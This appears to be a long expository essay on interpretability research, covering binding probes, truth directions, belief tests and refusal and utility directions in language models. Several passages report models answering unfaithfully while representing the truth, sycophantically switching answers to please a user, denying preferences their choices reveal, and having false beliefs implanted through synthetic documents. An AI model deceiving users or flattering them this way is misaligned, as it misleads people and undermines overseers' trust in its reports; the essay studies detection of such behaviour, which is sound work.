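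The same tags also worked in different texts. In texts with three people and three countries, accuracy was 88% using tags estimated from similar texts and 71% using tags from texts about coloured shapes. Chance was 33%. Shifting the words' apparent positions made little difference, which suggests the model wasn't simply pairing words that were close together.

### Reading whole propositions

In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) used tags to read complete propositions from Tulu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model. Each text gave two people a country, an occupation and a favourite food, so there were six propositions to recover.

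They began with separate probes for names, countries, occupations and foods. The country probe, for example, has a direction for each country. It measures a word's activation along each direction and returns the country with the highest score, or none if every score is too low. The method then assigns each country, occupation and food to the name with the best-matching tag. If the tag for "Peru" matches the tag for "Bob" better than the tag for "Alice", the output is LivesIn(Bob, Peru).

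To compare tags, the researchers had to find which part of an activation contains them. They first erased the tags in a text about two people by moving each pair of tags to its midpoint. In the table above, every last entry would become 0, and the model would have to guess. Then they looked for changes that restored the right answers. Changing Bob's last entry to 1 and Alice's to −1 helps only if the countries' entries are changed in the same way. The researchers therefore measured how much the effect of changing the names, *x*, depended on the change to the countries, *y*. If *F* is the average probability of the right answer, this is the second derivative ∂²*F*/∂*x*∂*y*. They found that 50 of the model's 5,120 dimensions were enough to capture the tags.

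The probes were trained only on texts made from simple templates, then tested on short stories and Spanish translations as well. For comparison, the model was asked direct questions about each text.

| Texts | Probes: all six right | Probes: overlap | Questions: all six right | Questions: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 97% | 0.99 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Stories | 55% | 0.90 | 93% | 0.98 |
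| Spanish | 26% | 0.78 | 40% | 0.78 |

Overlap is the number of propositions that appear in both the output and the correct list, divided by the number that appear in either. If one of six propositions is wrong, the overlap is 5/7, or about 0.71. Some of the errors in Spanish came from misidentifying the concepts, since the food probe found the right foods in only 58% of the Spanish texts.

The binding step was essential. When the researchers replaced the 50 dimensions with 50 random ones, the probes still identified the concepts almost perfectly but recovered all six propositions in almost none of the template texts. The overlap fell to 0.33, the score from assigning everything to the same person.

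These probes cover only a small range of propositions. Each category has 14 to 60 possible values, and there are only three relations. The method infers the relation from the category instead of probing for it, so a country always produces LivesIn. Given "Alice fled Laos" or "Alice has never lived in Laos", it could link Alice to Laos only by wrongly reporting that she lives there. The method also has trouble with more than two people. In a text about three, comparing tags did not clearly separate the second person from the third.

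### Does a shared tag make a proposition?

According to Tsvetkov, Chalmers takes these results as suggestive evidence that networks bind concepts into a single representation. Tsvetkov disagrees, calling the binding that Feng and colleagues found *associative*. The vectors for Bob and Peru have matching tags but remain separate, like two files with the same folder label. *Structural* binding would combine them into one representation, for example by joining the vectors for Bob, *lives* and Peru end to end. Tsvetkov adds that no vector represents the relation *lives*. On this view, the network contains only tagged concepts, and the probe turns them into a proposition.

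The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a stronger form of binding in the 1980s, using tensor products. Suppose Bob is (1, 2) and Alice is (3, 1). Adding them gives (4, 3) whoever admires whom. Smolensky's method also gives each role a vector, such as (1, 0) for the admirer and (0, 1) for the admired. It multiplies every entry for a person by every entry for that person's role, which produces a grid, and then adds the grids together:

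- "Bob admires Alice" has the rows (1, 3) and (2, 1).
- "Alice admires Bob" has the rows (3, 1) and (1, 2).

The left column always contains the admirer and the right column the admired, so a single grid records who admires whom. But the grid can get large. Content vectors with 1,000 entries and role vectors with 50 would need a grid with 50,000 entries.

Adding the tagged activations together loses the information about who lives where. The four activations in the earlier table sum to (10, 12, 0), and the sum would be the same if Bob lived in Laos and Alice in Peru. The tags show who lives where only because each word keeps its own activation, so Tsvetkov is right that these experiments don't reveal one vector for the whole proposition.

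But tensor products can run into a similar problem. If one grid has to hold both "Bob admires Alice" and "Carol admires Dan", the total is the same as for "Bob admires Dan" and "Carol admires Alice". Tsvetkov anticipates this and insists that the network must bind the filled roles to one another as well as binding each person to a role. One way to do that is to multiply in another vector, itself a kind of tag, that marks which proposition each person belongs to.

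A defender of propositional interpretability can also reply that tags are enough if the network itself uses them to put the parts together. In the swapping experiments, the model, not a probe, combined Bob with Laos when it answered the question. Feng and Steinhardt also tested whether a larger version of LLaMA could reason from the altered pairs. For example, it might be told that Elizabeth lives in the capital of France and that the person living in Paris likes tan, and then be asked which colour Elizabeth likes. Accuracy was 73% to 79% before any swap, 24% to 28% after swapping one set of tags, and 71% to 77% after swapping both. The pairing therefore affected a further inference, as one would expect of a proposition.

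Tsvetkov and this defender disagree about how unified a representation has to be, so they could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the network represents a proposition. Separating overlapping directions more cleanly wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

The missing relation is a more practical problem, which experiments could address. In the experiments on tags, either the wording of the question or the category of the answer supplied the relation. A harder text would be "Bob was born in Peru and works in Laos. Alice was born in Laos and works in Peru." Each person is linked to both countries, so a tag shared by a person and a country wouldn't show whether the person was born there or works there. Feng and Steinhardt found that swapping tags worked almost perfectly for statements with three parts, such as "Carol from Italy likes arts", but names, countries and hobbies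 are different kinds of things, so the category still indicates the relation.

They also found one task in which the network's binding was closer to structural. One multiple-choice text assigned letters to the options "Negative" and "Positive", and a second text swapped the letters. When they copied the activations for the end of each option and the space after it from one text to the other, nearly all the model's answers changed. The words at those points were identical in both texts, so the activations must have contained information about the letter as well as the option. Networks may therefore use different forms of binding for different tasks.

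### How networks look up what belongs together

More recent work has traced how a network answers questions about the things it has bound. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied stories such as one where Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. They found that Llama 3 70B gives each character, object and drink a label for its order of appearance. The activation at "coffee" combines the labels for the second character, the second object and the second drink.

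When a question mentions Carla and the cup, the network looks back for the place with matching character and object labels and finds the label "second drink" there. It then looks back again for the word with that label and retrieves "coffee". Prakash and colleagues call each step a lookback.

An experiment supports this account. The researchers took the activation at the end of another prompt, whose answer was "tea", the first drink in its story, and inserted it into the coffee story. When they inserted it after layer 56, the model answered "tea". When they inserted it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which was not the correct answer to either question. Beer was the first drink in the coffee story, so at those layers the activation must have carried something like "first drink" rather than the name of a drink.

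This partly supports structural binding, since one activation contains labels for all three items, though not the contents they label. Someone who could read only that activation might learn that the second character goes with the second object, but not that these are Carla and the cup.

Order of appearance becomes less reliable in long lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used texts such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", followed by the question of what Tim loves. They replaced an activation at the end of the prompt with one from another text, where the question was about Ann, who came second and loved pie. The model's new answer indicates what it was using to find the drink or food:

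- "Jam" if it uses order, because jam comes second in the original text.
- "Ale" if it uses the name Ann, because Ann loves ale in the original text.
- "Pie" if it has a pointer directly to the word "pie".

When a list contained 20 pairs or larger groups, order was decisive near the beginning and the end but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle, where the other two mechanisms had more influence. For one small model, Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined all three mechanisms to predict the probability of each possible answer. These predictions scored 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. Predictions based on order alone scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 for treating every answer as equally likely. The same mixture of mechanisms appeared in all nine models they studied. A probe that relied only on order could therefore get the middle of a long list wrong even when the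 network would answer correctly.

Probes that read from a single place may also fail to find all the facts. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) examined texts in which objects move between boxes. In Llama 3.1 70B, the activation at the final token did not contain a consistent record of what was in every box. A probe can score well without such a record. If seven boxes contain three objects each, a probe that always answers "not in this box" gets 18 of the 21 objects right for each box. A thought log might have to collect propositions from many tokens, and the network might not put some of them together until it is asked a question.

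### What a decoded proposition leaves open

As with "kill humans", decoding a proposition doesn't show whether the model believes it. Feng and Steinhardt write that a model "believes" a text when its answers fit the text, but they explain in a footnote that this is only shorthand.

Feng and colleagues go further and describe the decoded propositions as the model's beliefs about the passage. To support this, they put the instruction "Always answer the opposite" before their texts. On the template texts, the model's answers then gave all six propositions correctly only 7% of the time, while the probes still did so 98% of the time. They also trained the model to answer questions about Spanish texts wrongly. Its answers then had no overlap with the correct propositions, but the propositions decoded by the probes still had an overlap of 0.68. They concluded that the model can represent a passage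 faithfully while answering unfaithfully.

These results show that the representation does not simply follow the model's answer. But a model has to represent what a passage says in order to answer the opposite, whether or not it believes the passage, so the probes may have decoded only what the text says.

The stories about Bob and Carla raise a similar difficulty, because the lookbacks retrieve what a character believes, and the model need not share that belief. Steele, Wen and Han (2026) found in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* that the part of the activation holding such a value does not indicate whether it is a character's belief or reality. If one text states that Alice lives in Laos, another asks the reader to suppose it, and a third says that she wishes it were true, the current propositional probes could return LivesIn(Alice, Laos) for all three.

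## Testing whether a state is a belief

A model can represent that Alice lives in Laos without believing it. Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose conditions that a state should meet to count as a belief. They look for an internal tag that marks sentences as true or false, perhaps with some degree of confidence, and that the model uses to work out what to write. The tag should be accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects and used as beliefs are. A state can meet each condition more or less fully.

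### Accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use

Individual beliefs can be false, but Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy because a model's beliefs should help explain why it performs well, and mostly false beliefs would not. They compare this with interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where the interpreter has to start by assuming that the speaker is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. A researcher can therefore test accuracy on questions whose answers the model has almost certainly learned, such as which country Paris is in. But most Westerners believe that Paris is in France, and anyone can check it online. On such easy questions, a state that tracks what most Westerners believe, or what is easy to check, would score as well as one that tracks truth.

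Testing coherence doesn't require knowing which sentences are true. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a model shouldn't tag both "even" and "odd" as true. The tag for "A is to the left of B" should match the tag for "B is to the right of A" and be the opposite of the tag for "A is not to the left of B". Two sentences joined by "and" should be tagged as true exactly when each is tagged as true on its own. But fiction can be as coherent as fact, so a tag for what is true in some imaginary world would pass all these checks.

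Uniformity means that the same decoding method works for different subjects, such as cities, numbers and job applicants. If a high score means "true" for cities and "false" for numbers, the condition isn't met. Uniformity matters because researchers most want to know what a model believes when they can't check the answer themselves, and they then have to rely on a method they tested on other subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that the condition is partly a matter of convenience, since a model could keep track of the truth in different ways for different subjects. Uniformity alone is also weak evidence of belief, because a direction that represents sentence length works the same way for every subject too.

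A researcher can test use by changing the tag and checking whether the model does worse in the way that a false belief would make it do worse. If she changes the tag on "umbrellas help keep people dry", the model's advice for a rainy day should suffer. This test is harder than the one for grammatical number, where "are" should become "is", because the effects of a belief depend on the model's other states. A model that aims to inform people and a model that aims to deceive them would both do better with more true beliefs, but they would write opposite things. Many states also affect answers without being beliefs. For example, a direction that makes the word "yes" more likely would change the answers to many unrelated questions.

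### How to build a truth probe

Most researchers begin with accuracy. They train a probe on true and false statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", using the activation at the final full stop, by which point the model can have gathered information from the whole sentence. They subtract the average activation and call the result *h*. Training then finds a direction *w* for which

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*w*·*h*))

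is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. Here *w*·*h* is the activation's score along *w*. A score of 2 gives a probability of 0.88, and a score of −2 gives 0.12. Researchers call *w* a truth direction.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) built truth probes that used a small neural network instead of a single direction. Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) tested these probes on sentences containing "not". On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences. Marks and Tegmark (2024) had more success with single directions, which worked across several topics and sentence structures. They also tested whether the model used these directions, by asking it whether a statement was true while shifting its activations from the true side to the false side. In some cases, however, they found that the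 direction for ordinary statements about cities differed from the direction for negated ones.

Bürger and colleagues (2024) explained the trouble with negation by finding two directions. A general one separates true statements from false ones whether or not they contain "not". The other works just as well on ordinary statements, but on negated ones it swaps true and false. The scores below are invented.

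| Statement | True? | General direction | Reversing direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is in Australia | No | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Australia | Yes | 1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | No | −1 | 1 |

The last two columns are identical for the ordinary statements, so training a probe only on those can't separate the general direction from the reversing direction. If the probe uses the reversing direction, it gets every negated statement wrong. If it adds the two columns, every negated statement scores 0, which doesn't indicate whether the statement is true or false. The reversing direction might only record whether Paris and France go together, whatever the sentence says about them.

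In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that the relative strength of the two directions changes with depth. At layer 7 of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction about 10%. Probes trained on ordinary statements at layers 4 to 10 sorted negated statements almost perfectly backwards. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, the two directions were about equal. By the middle layers the general direction dominated, and probes trained on ordinary statements also worked on negated ones. Two studies of the same model could therefore get different results on negation only because they used different layers.

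The choice of model may also matter. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that failures under negation were due more to the model than to the probe, and they compared Llama models of up to 70 billion parameters. According to Poulis and colleagues, Bao's team found that truth directions carried over well to simple logical variants of a statement but less well to harder question-answering tasks.

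### Finding a truth direction without labels

Labels record what the researcher thinks is true, which is a drawback if the aim is to find out what the model thinks. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used coherence instead. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (*x*+) and "Are cats mammals? No" (*x*−). To remove the effect of the final word, it subtracts the average activation for all the "Yes" texts from each of them, and does the same for the "No" texts. A probe then gives each text a probability of being true, and training adjusts the probe to minimise the average of

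(*p*(*x*+) − (1 − *p*(*x*−)))² + min(*p*(*x*+), *p*(*x*−))².

The first term is 0 when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term requires one of the probabilities to be close to 0.

| *p*(*x*+) | *p*(*x*−) | First term | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
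| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Swapping 0.9 and 0.1 leaves the total unchanged, so the method sorts answers into two groups without showing which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored it using whichever labelling was more accurate. It averaged 71.2% accuracy over five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels.

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" describes an experiment in which wrongly answered questions were added to the start of prompts for the language model UnifiedQA. The accuracy of the model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of a probe trained on its activations went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The probe had apparently found something other than what the model was about to write.

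A probe that minimises this loss need not have found a belief. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that a probe can minimise the loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions. Let *h* be 1 if a question mentions an animal and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose that a probe gives *p*(*x*+) = *h* and *p*(*x*−) = 1 − *h*. The first term of the loss is (*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*)))² = 0. The second is also 0, because either *h* or 1 − *h* is 0. Yet this probe answers "yes" to every question that mentions an animal and "no" to all the others. The loss is 0 for any probe that outputs 1 for one version of each question and 0 for the other. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, or that a single direction could produce one.

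Farquhar and colleagues tested contrast-consistent search, mostly on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They used it to classify film reviews as positive or negative, after adding either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Its accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and in many training runs it sorted the prompts perfectly by which of the two words they ended with.

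In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gave her opinion of the review. The researchers chose this opinion at random, and the probes predicted it instead of the review's sentiment. In another task, the prompt explained Alice's general position but didn't give her answer for each text. On texts about companies, nearly half of the training runs still produced probes that predicted her opinion.

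These prompts arguably invite the model to agree with Alice, since they end with "What do you think? I think it is", and someone who copies Alice would continue with her answer. If so, the probe may have found what the speaker would say next rather than what the model believes. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points to a weakness in the method. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, but the next most prominent difference need not be knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues also note that taking the direction of greatest variation is about 97% as effective as contrast-consistent search in the original experiments, so the coherence requirement seems to contribute little.

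### Whether one direction works everywhere

Probes trained on one task often fail on another. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) found that probes trained on fact-recall tasks worked on one another's tasks, but probes mostly failed to transfer between other pairs of tasks. They concluded that different tasks have separate truth directions. However, their probes predicted whether the model's answer was correct, not whether the model believed it. They also counted directions as nearly perpendicular when the overlap was below 0.5, which includes any angle above 60 degrees.

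Two probes can point in very different directions and still give identical scores. For example, (1, 5) and (1, −5) are nearly opposite, but they score every activation the same if its second entry is always 0. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) therefore measured the overlap between probes in a way that gives more weight to the dimensions in which activations vary most. This measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56% for ordinary overlap. They argue that general and specialised truth directions both exist, and that a probe trained on one subject finds a mixture of them. A probe's failure to transfer therefore doesn't rule out a general direction.

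Probes do worse on harder questions. Poulis and colleagues tested them on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". They measured how often a true statement scored higher than a false one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On lists of five cities, a probe trained on lists of that length scored 0.82, while one trained on lists of two scored 0.57. Probes also did badly on sums with three operations. The researchers compared the probes with the correct answers but didn't examine the model's own answers, so the probes may have done badly because the model couldn't do the sums and had no belief for them to find.

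When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple facts, the truth direction became almost perpendicular to the direction for the facts alone. But the question also made probes trained on arithmetic work better on facts. The model may not fully assess a statement until the prompt calls for it.

A model should also be able to neither believe nor disbelieve a statement. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) gave binary probes statements that they had labelled as neither true nor false, and the probes often confidently classified them as one or the other. Familiarity may partly explain this. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered statements to look less and less like a model's training text, and concluded that truth probes rely on superficial resemblance to that text.

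*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a test of stability. It relabels some of the "neither" statements as true and counts how many ordinary truths are then no longer classed as beliefs. If relabelling statements about invented things changes whether a model counts as believing that Paris is in France, the method's boundary between belief and non-belief is probably arbitrary.

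### What the direction may track instead

Schouten and colleagues (2025), whose work Poulis and colleagues review, found that placing a premise before a statement can also change how a probe classifies the statement. The table pairs each alternative to belief discussed so far with a case that would distinguish it from belief.

| Alternative | Case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible wording | "Paris is not in France" | Early-layer probes get negated statements backwards (Poulis and colleagues) |
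| What the text asserts | A premise before the statement | The probe's verdict can change (Schouten and colleagues) |
| What a speaker would say | Alice's opinion of a review | Unlabelled methods predict her opinion (Farquhar and colleagues) |
| Approval | A user who favours a different answer | Probes trained on facts do little better than chance (Ying and colleagues) |

The last case comes from a dataset of sycophantic answers. Ying and colleagues asked models science and mathematics questions, then repeated the questions with a biography of a highly qualified user and the answer that user favoured. When a model switched to the user's answer, they counted it as lying, although its belief might have changed. Probes trained mainly on factual statements scored 0.62 at detecting these switches in the chat version of Llama 70B, compared with 0.74 in the version before chat training.

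The prompts in a second dataset told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement went against the instruction and counted as a lie. On this dataset, a probe that tracks literal truth should score near 0, and one that tracks whether the model does what the user expects should score near 1. Across the two lying datasets, the probes scored about 0.55, which suggests that they don't cleanly track either property.

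Successful probes also raise doubts about whether they detect belief. Ying and colleagues trained probes on five kinds of truth, and the probes worked well across all five. One kind was facts about fiction, such as that Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor. A direction that groups this with the boiling point of water might track what is true according to the relevant text, though a model could also believe that this happens in the story. Another kind was ethical. "I told the jury the correct information" counted as true because telling a jury the truth is right, but a sentence that reports lying to a jury can also be true. If one direction separates both facts from falsehoods and good conduct from bad, it may be closer to approval than to belief.

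A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, including both kinds of lying, so it came closest to meeting the uniformity condition. It did worse on the use condition. When Ying and colleagues steered Llama 8B, the specialised directions raised the odds of a correct answer over an incorrect one by about 5% on average, while this probe's general direction lowered them by about 7%. The effects are small, and the questions were all factual, which favours the specialised directions. Still, the direction that works best as a detector may not be one that the model uses.

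### Editing a fact

Editing a model's weights is a more demanding test of use than changing an activation, because the edit should affect everything that depends on the belief rather than a single run. Meng and colleagues edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They used a method called causal tracing to look for where a model stores a fact. They ran the model on a sentence about the fact, then ran it again with noise added to the subject's name so that it no longer predicted the answer. Then they copied activations from the clean run into the noisy one. If the probability of "Paris" is 0.9 in the clean run, 0.1 in the noisy run and 0.7 after copying, the copied activations have restored 0.6 of the lost 0.8, or three quarters.

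Such a trace is easy to overinterpret. If the noise is too weak, the model still gives the answer and there is nothing to restore. If the answer needs two activations together, copying either one alone may do nothing. An activation that restores the answer may only be passing it on from an earlier layer, so the trace doesn't establish which weights store the fact or which ones to edit.

Nor does an edited answer show an edited belief. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false claims, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B, and measured how deeply the model believed them. The claims ranged from plausible news after the model's training data ended to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Slocum and colleagues compared three ways of implanting them:

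- A system prompt, chosen as the most convincing of 20.
- AlphaEdit, which makes targeted changes to the weights in the tradition of Meng and colleagues.
- Further training on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treat the claim as true.

Slocum and colleagues tested how far a belief spread by giving models tasks that depended on it indirectly. A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F should use that figure when it writes code for a smart oven, and should allow for hotter ovens when it estimates a bakery's maintenance budget. For most claims, models passed this test whether they got the claim from a prompt or from documents. Editing a model with AlphaEdit often changed only one consequence of a claim, though the researchers had to break each story into single-sentence edits to use this method.

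The researchers then challenged these beliefs by telling the models that their training had included something false, asking them to find the errors in a text, and having another model argue with them for four turns. Models that had received the claim in a prompt often gave it up, while models trained on documents mostly kept it, except for the most absurd claims. Giving the document-trained models up to 1,200 tokens of extra reasoning made almost no difference.

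The results for absurd claims were sometimes inconsistent. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The model's behaviour is clear enough, but there is disagreement over how much of it a belief requires, so a better method of separating directions wouldn't settle whether the model believes the law.

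Training also changed beliefs in a way people might find strange, since it made no difference whether the documents attributed their claims to respected institutions, invented ones or no one. Consistency and direct repetition mattered more. None of Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions covers how a belief should respond to evidence, and they leave open whether a model's beliefs must be stable over time.

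Because the implanted claims are false, they also show whether a truth probe tracks what is true or what the model treats as true. Slocum and colleagues trained standard probes on 200 general knowledge questions, then applied them to the implanted claims. After either prompting or training on documents, the probes usually classified the false claim as true and the fact it replaced as false, so they were not simply tracking the truth. But they classified claims from prompts, which the models soon stopped asserting, in much the same way as claims from documents, which the models kept asserting when challenged. A standard probe may therefore detect claims that a model accepts only temporarily.

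In a stricter test, the researchers looked for any direction in the model's activations that could expose the implanted falsehoods. They implanted 20 true and 20 false claims in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 topics they left unaltered. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. The probe identified most of the false claims, but when the claims had been implanted by training the model on documents, it missed all those about recent news and three of the five about earlier events.

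A probe's ability to tell the two kinds of claim apart doesn't show that the model disbelieves the implanted ones. When Slocum and colleagues examined the stricter probe with a sparse autoencoder, they found features for hypothetical situations, which might mean that the model treats the implanted claims as suppositions. They also found features for how normal a text seems. The invented documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, and a probe could detect that difference even if the model believed both kinds of claim equally.

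## Testing whether a state is a desire

Researchers can use an atlas to label statements for training a truth probe, but they have no comparable reference for what a language model wants. They can ask the model, but its developers trained it to give suitable answers to such questions. They can also observe its choices, which sometimes conflict with its answers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o choose between many pairs of outcomes and inferred that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They report that the model may deny such a preference when asked directly.

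If a probe trained on a model's choices predicts them well, something in the activations correlates with choosing. This could be a desire, a habit or a forecast of what a helpful assistant would pick. To tell these apart, researchers need some idea of what a desire does.

### What a desire should do

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, quote Robert Stalnaker's version of the principle that a desire leads to acts that would fulfil it if one's beliefs were true. This principle suggests what to look for in a network that wants a door shut. The desire should persist while the network believes the door is open, even through interruptions. It should rank options, so that the network prefers a closed door to a half-open one. The desire should also lead the network to use whatever means it believes will work, and stop driving its actions once it believes the door is shut, even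 if that belief is false.

Suppose a network can press a button or pull a lever. The table compares a desire that a door be shut with a mere habit of pressing the button.

| What the network believes | With the desire | With the habit |
|---|---|---|
| The door is open and the button shuts it | Presses the button | Presses the button |
| The door is open, the button is broken and the lever works | Pulls the lever | Presses the button |
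| The door is already shut | Does nothing | Presses the button |

To distinguish the two, the researcher has to change what the network believes. She can't tell them apart by watching the network in the first situation, however many times she repeats it.

A system can have some of these marks without the others. A thermostat stops the heating once its reading reaches the setting, but it can't switch to an electric heater if the boiler fails. The last mark applies only to desires that an event can fulfil. Someone who wants to be honest doesn't stop wanting that after telling the truth once.

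### Refusing a request and judging it harmful

The refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues reported could represent a desire not to help, a belief that the request is harmful, or just preparation for writing "Sorry, I cannot". Tsvetkov describes a reading on which it determines whether the model desires to answer. Researchers find the direction by subtracting the average activations for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. This method may not separate the three possibilities, because a model that has learned to refuse harmful requests may also judge them to be harmful.

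Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the judgement that a request is harmful from the refusal in three small chat models. They used cases where the models mistakenly refused harmless requests, such as one about how to "kill the lights" in a room, or accepted harmful ones. In these cases, a state that tracks harm should differ from one that tracks refusal.

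The researchers recorded activations at the last token of the user's request and at the end of the fixed text that a chat program adds between the request and the model's reply. At each point, they computed one average for harmful requests that the model refused and another for harmless requests that it accepted. They then checked which average was closer to the activations for the model's mistakes, which were refusing harmless requests and accepting harmful ones. At the end of the request, refused harmless requests mostly resembled other harmless requests, and accepted harmful requests mostly resembled other harmful ones. By the end of the added text, the refused harmless requests resembled other refused requests, and the accepted harmful requests resembled other accepted ones. The models therefore seem to represent harmfulness at the end of the request and, a few tokens later, whether they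 will refuse.

Each point also gave a direction, and in Llama 2 the two directions overlapped by only about 0.1. Yet adding either one could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction produced refusals in up to 94% of cases, and adding the refusal direction did so in up to 100%. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in the other two models.

To show that the directions work differently, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question asking whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request the right answer is "No", which is also how a refusal might begin. Adding the harmfulness direction made the model switch to "Certainly", as if it now took the request to be harmful. Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No".

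This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction carries something like a judgement, since it affects both whether the model helps and its answers about the request. The evidence that the refusal direction is a desire is much weaker. Someone who doesn't want to help with a harmless request can still admit that it is harmless, so the unchanged "No" is consistent with a desire. But subtracting the direction tended to make the model answer "Certainly" and so call a harmless request harmful. Losing the desire to refuse shouldn't have that effect. The result makes more sense if the direction mainly affects whether the model writes words of refusal or agreement, and Zhao and colleagues likewise conclude that it mostly carries surface-level signals.

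Their results are compatible with a desire elsewhere in the model. If a model believes that a request is harmful and wants to avoid contributing to harm, it will refuse. In that explanation, the harmfulness direction corresponds to the belief, and the refusal direction, which comes last, is closer to a decision. The desire might then lie in the weights connecting the two directions. Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions vary with the type of harm, while refusal directions are more alike across types, as one would expect if many different judgements lead to the same decision. Wollschläger and colleagues found several refusal directions, but that alone doesn't show that refusal is a desire rather than a decision.

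### From choices to a utility scale

Refusal is a response to a single request, while desires should also rank options against each other. Mazeika and colleagues looked for such a ranking in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked each model which of two it would prefer. Because models can favour whichever option comes first, they asked about each pair in both orders and combined the answers.

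They then looked for numbers that would explain the choices. In their method, which goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, each outcome has an average utility *μ* and a variance *σ*² that allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²)),

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. Suppose that a parrot has an average utility of 1, a goldfish 0 and a wasp −1, all with a variance of 0.5. The model should choose the parrot over the goldfish 84% of the time, and the goldfish over the wasp equally often. It should choose the parrot over the wasp 98% of the time, which the researchers can check against choices that they left out when fitting the numbers.

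These predictions were more accurate for larger models. Larger models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers the parrot to the goldfish, the goldfish to the wasp and the wasp to the parrot. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if a model decided each pair with a coin toss.

Mazeika and colleagues looked for the utilities inside the models by training linear probes to predict the mean and variance of each outcome's utility from the activations for its description. Each probe received one outcome at a time, so it couldn't detect which option the model was about to choose. In larger models, the choices predicted from the probes came close to those predicted from the fitted utilities. But the activations also represent what an outcome is about. If a model reliably prefers pets to insects, a probe could predict its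 choices from the topic alone, without finding anything that represents how much the model wants the outcome.

Two other experiments tested more than ranking. One tested whether models value means according to the ends they are likely to bring about. The researchers wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting states that could lead to a good or a bad result with some probability. For example, if studying gives a 70% chance of passing an exam and not studying gives 20%, and passing is worth 1 and failing 0, then studying should be worth 0.7 and not studying 0.2. The utilities of larger models fitted this pattern better. The fit was poor when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, so the pattern wasn't just a product of flexible fitting. A harder test would be to convince a model that studying no longer helps and see whether it stops valuing studying, since a model that has merely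 read a lot of praise for studying might continue to value it.

In the other experiment, models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. The scale therefore predicts something besides answers of "A" or "B", but the experiment measured only what models said they would do.

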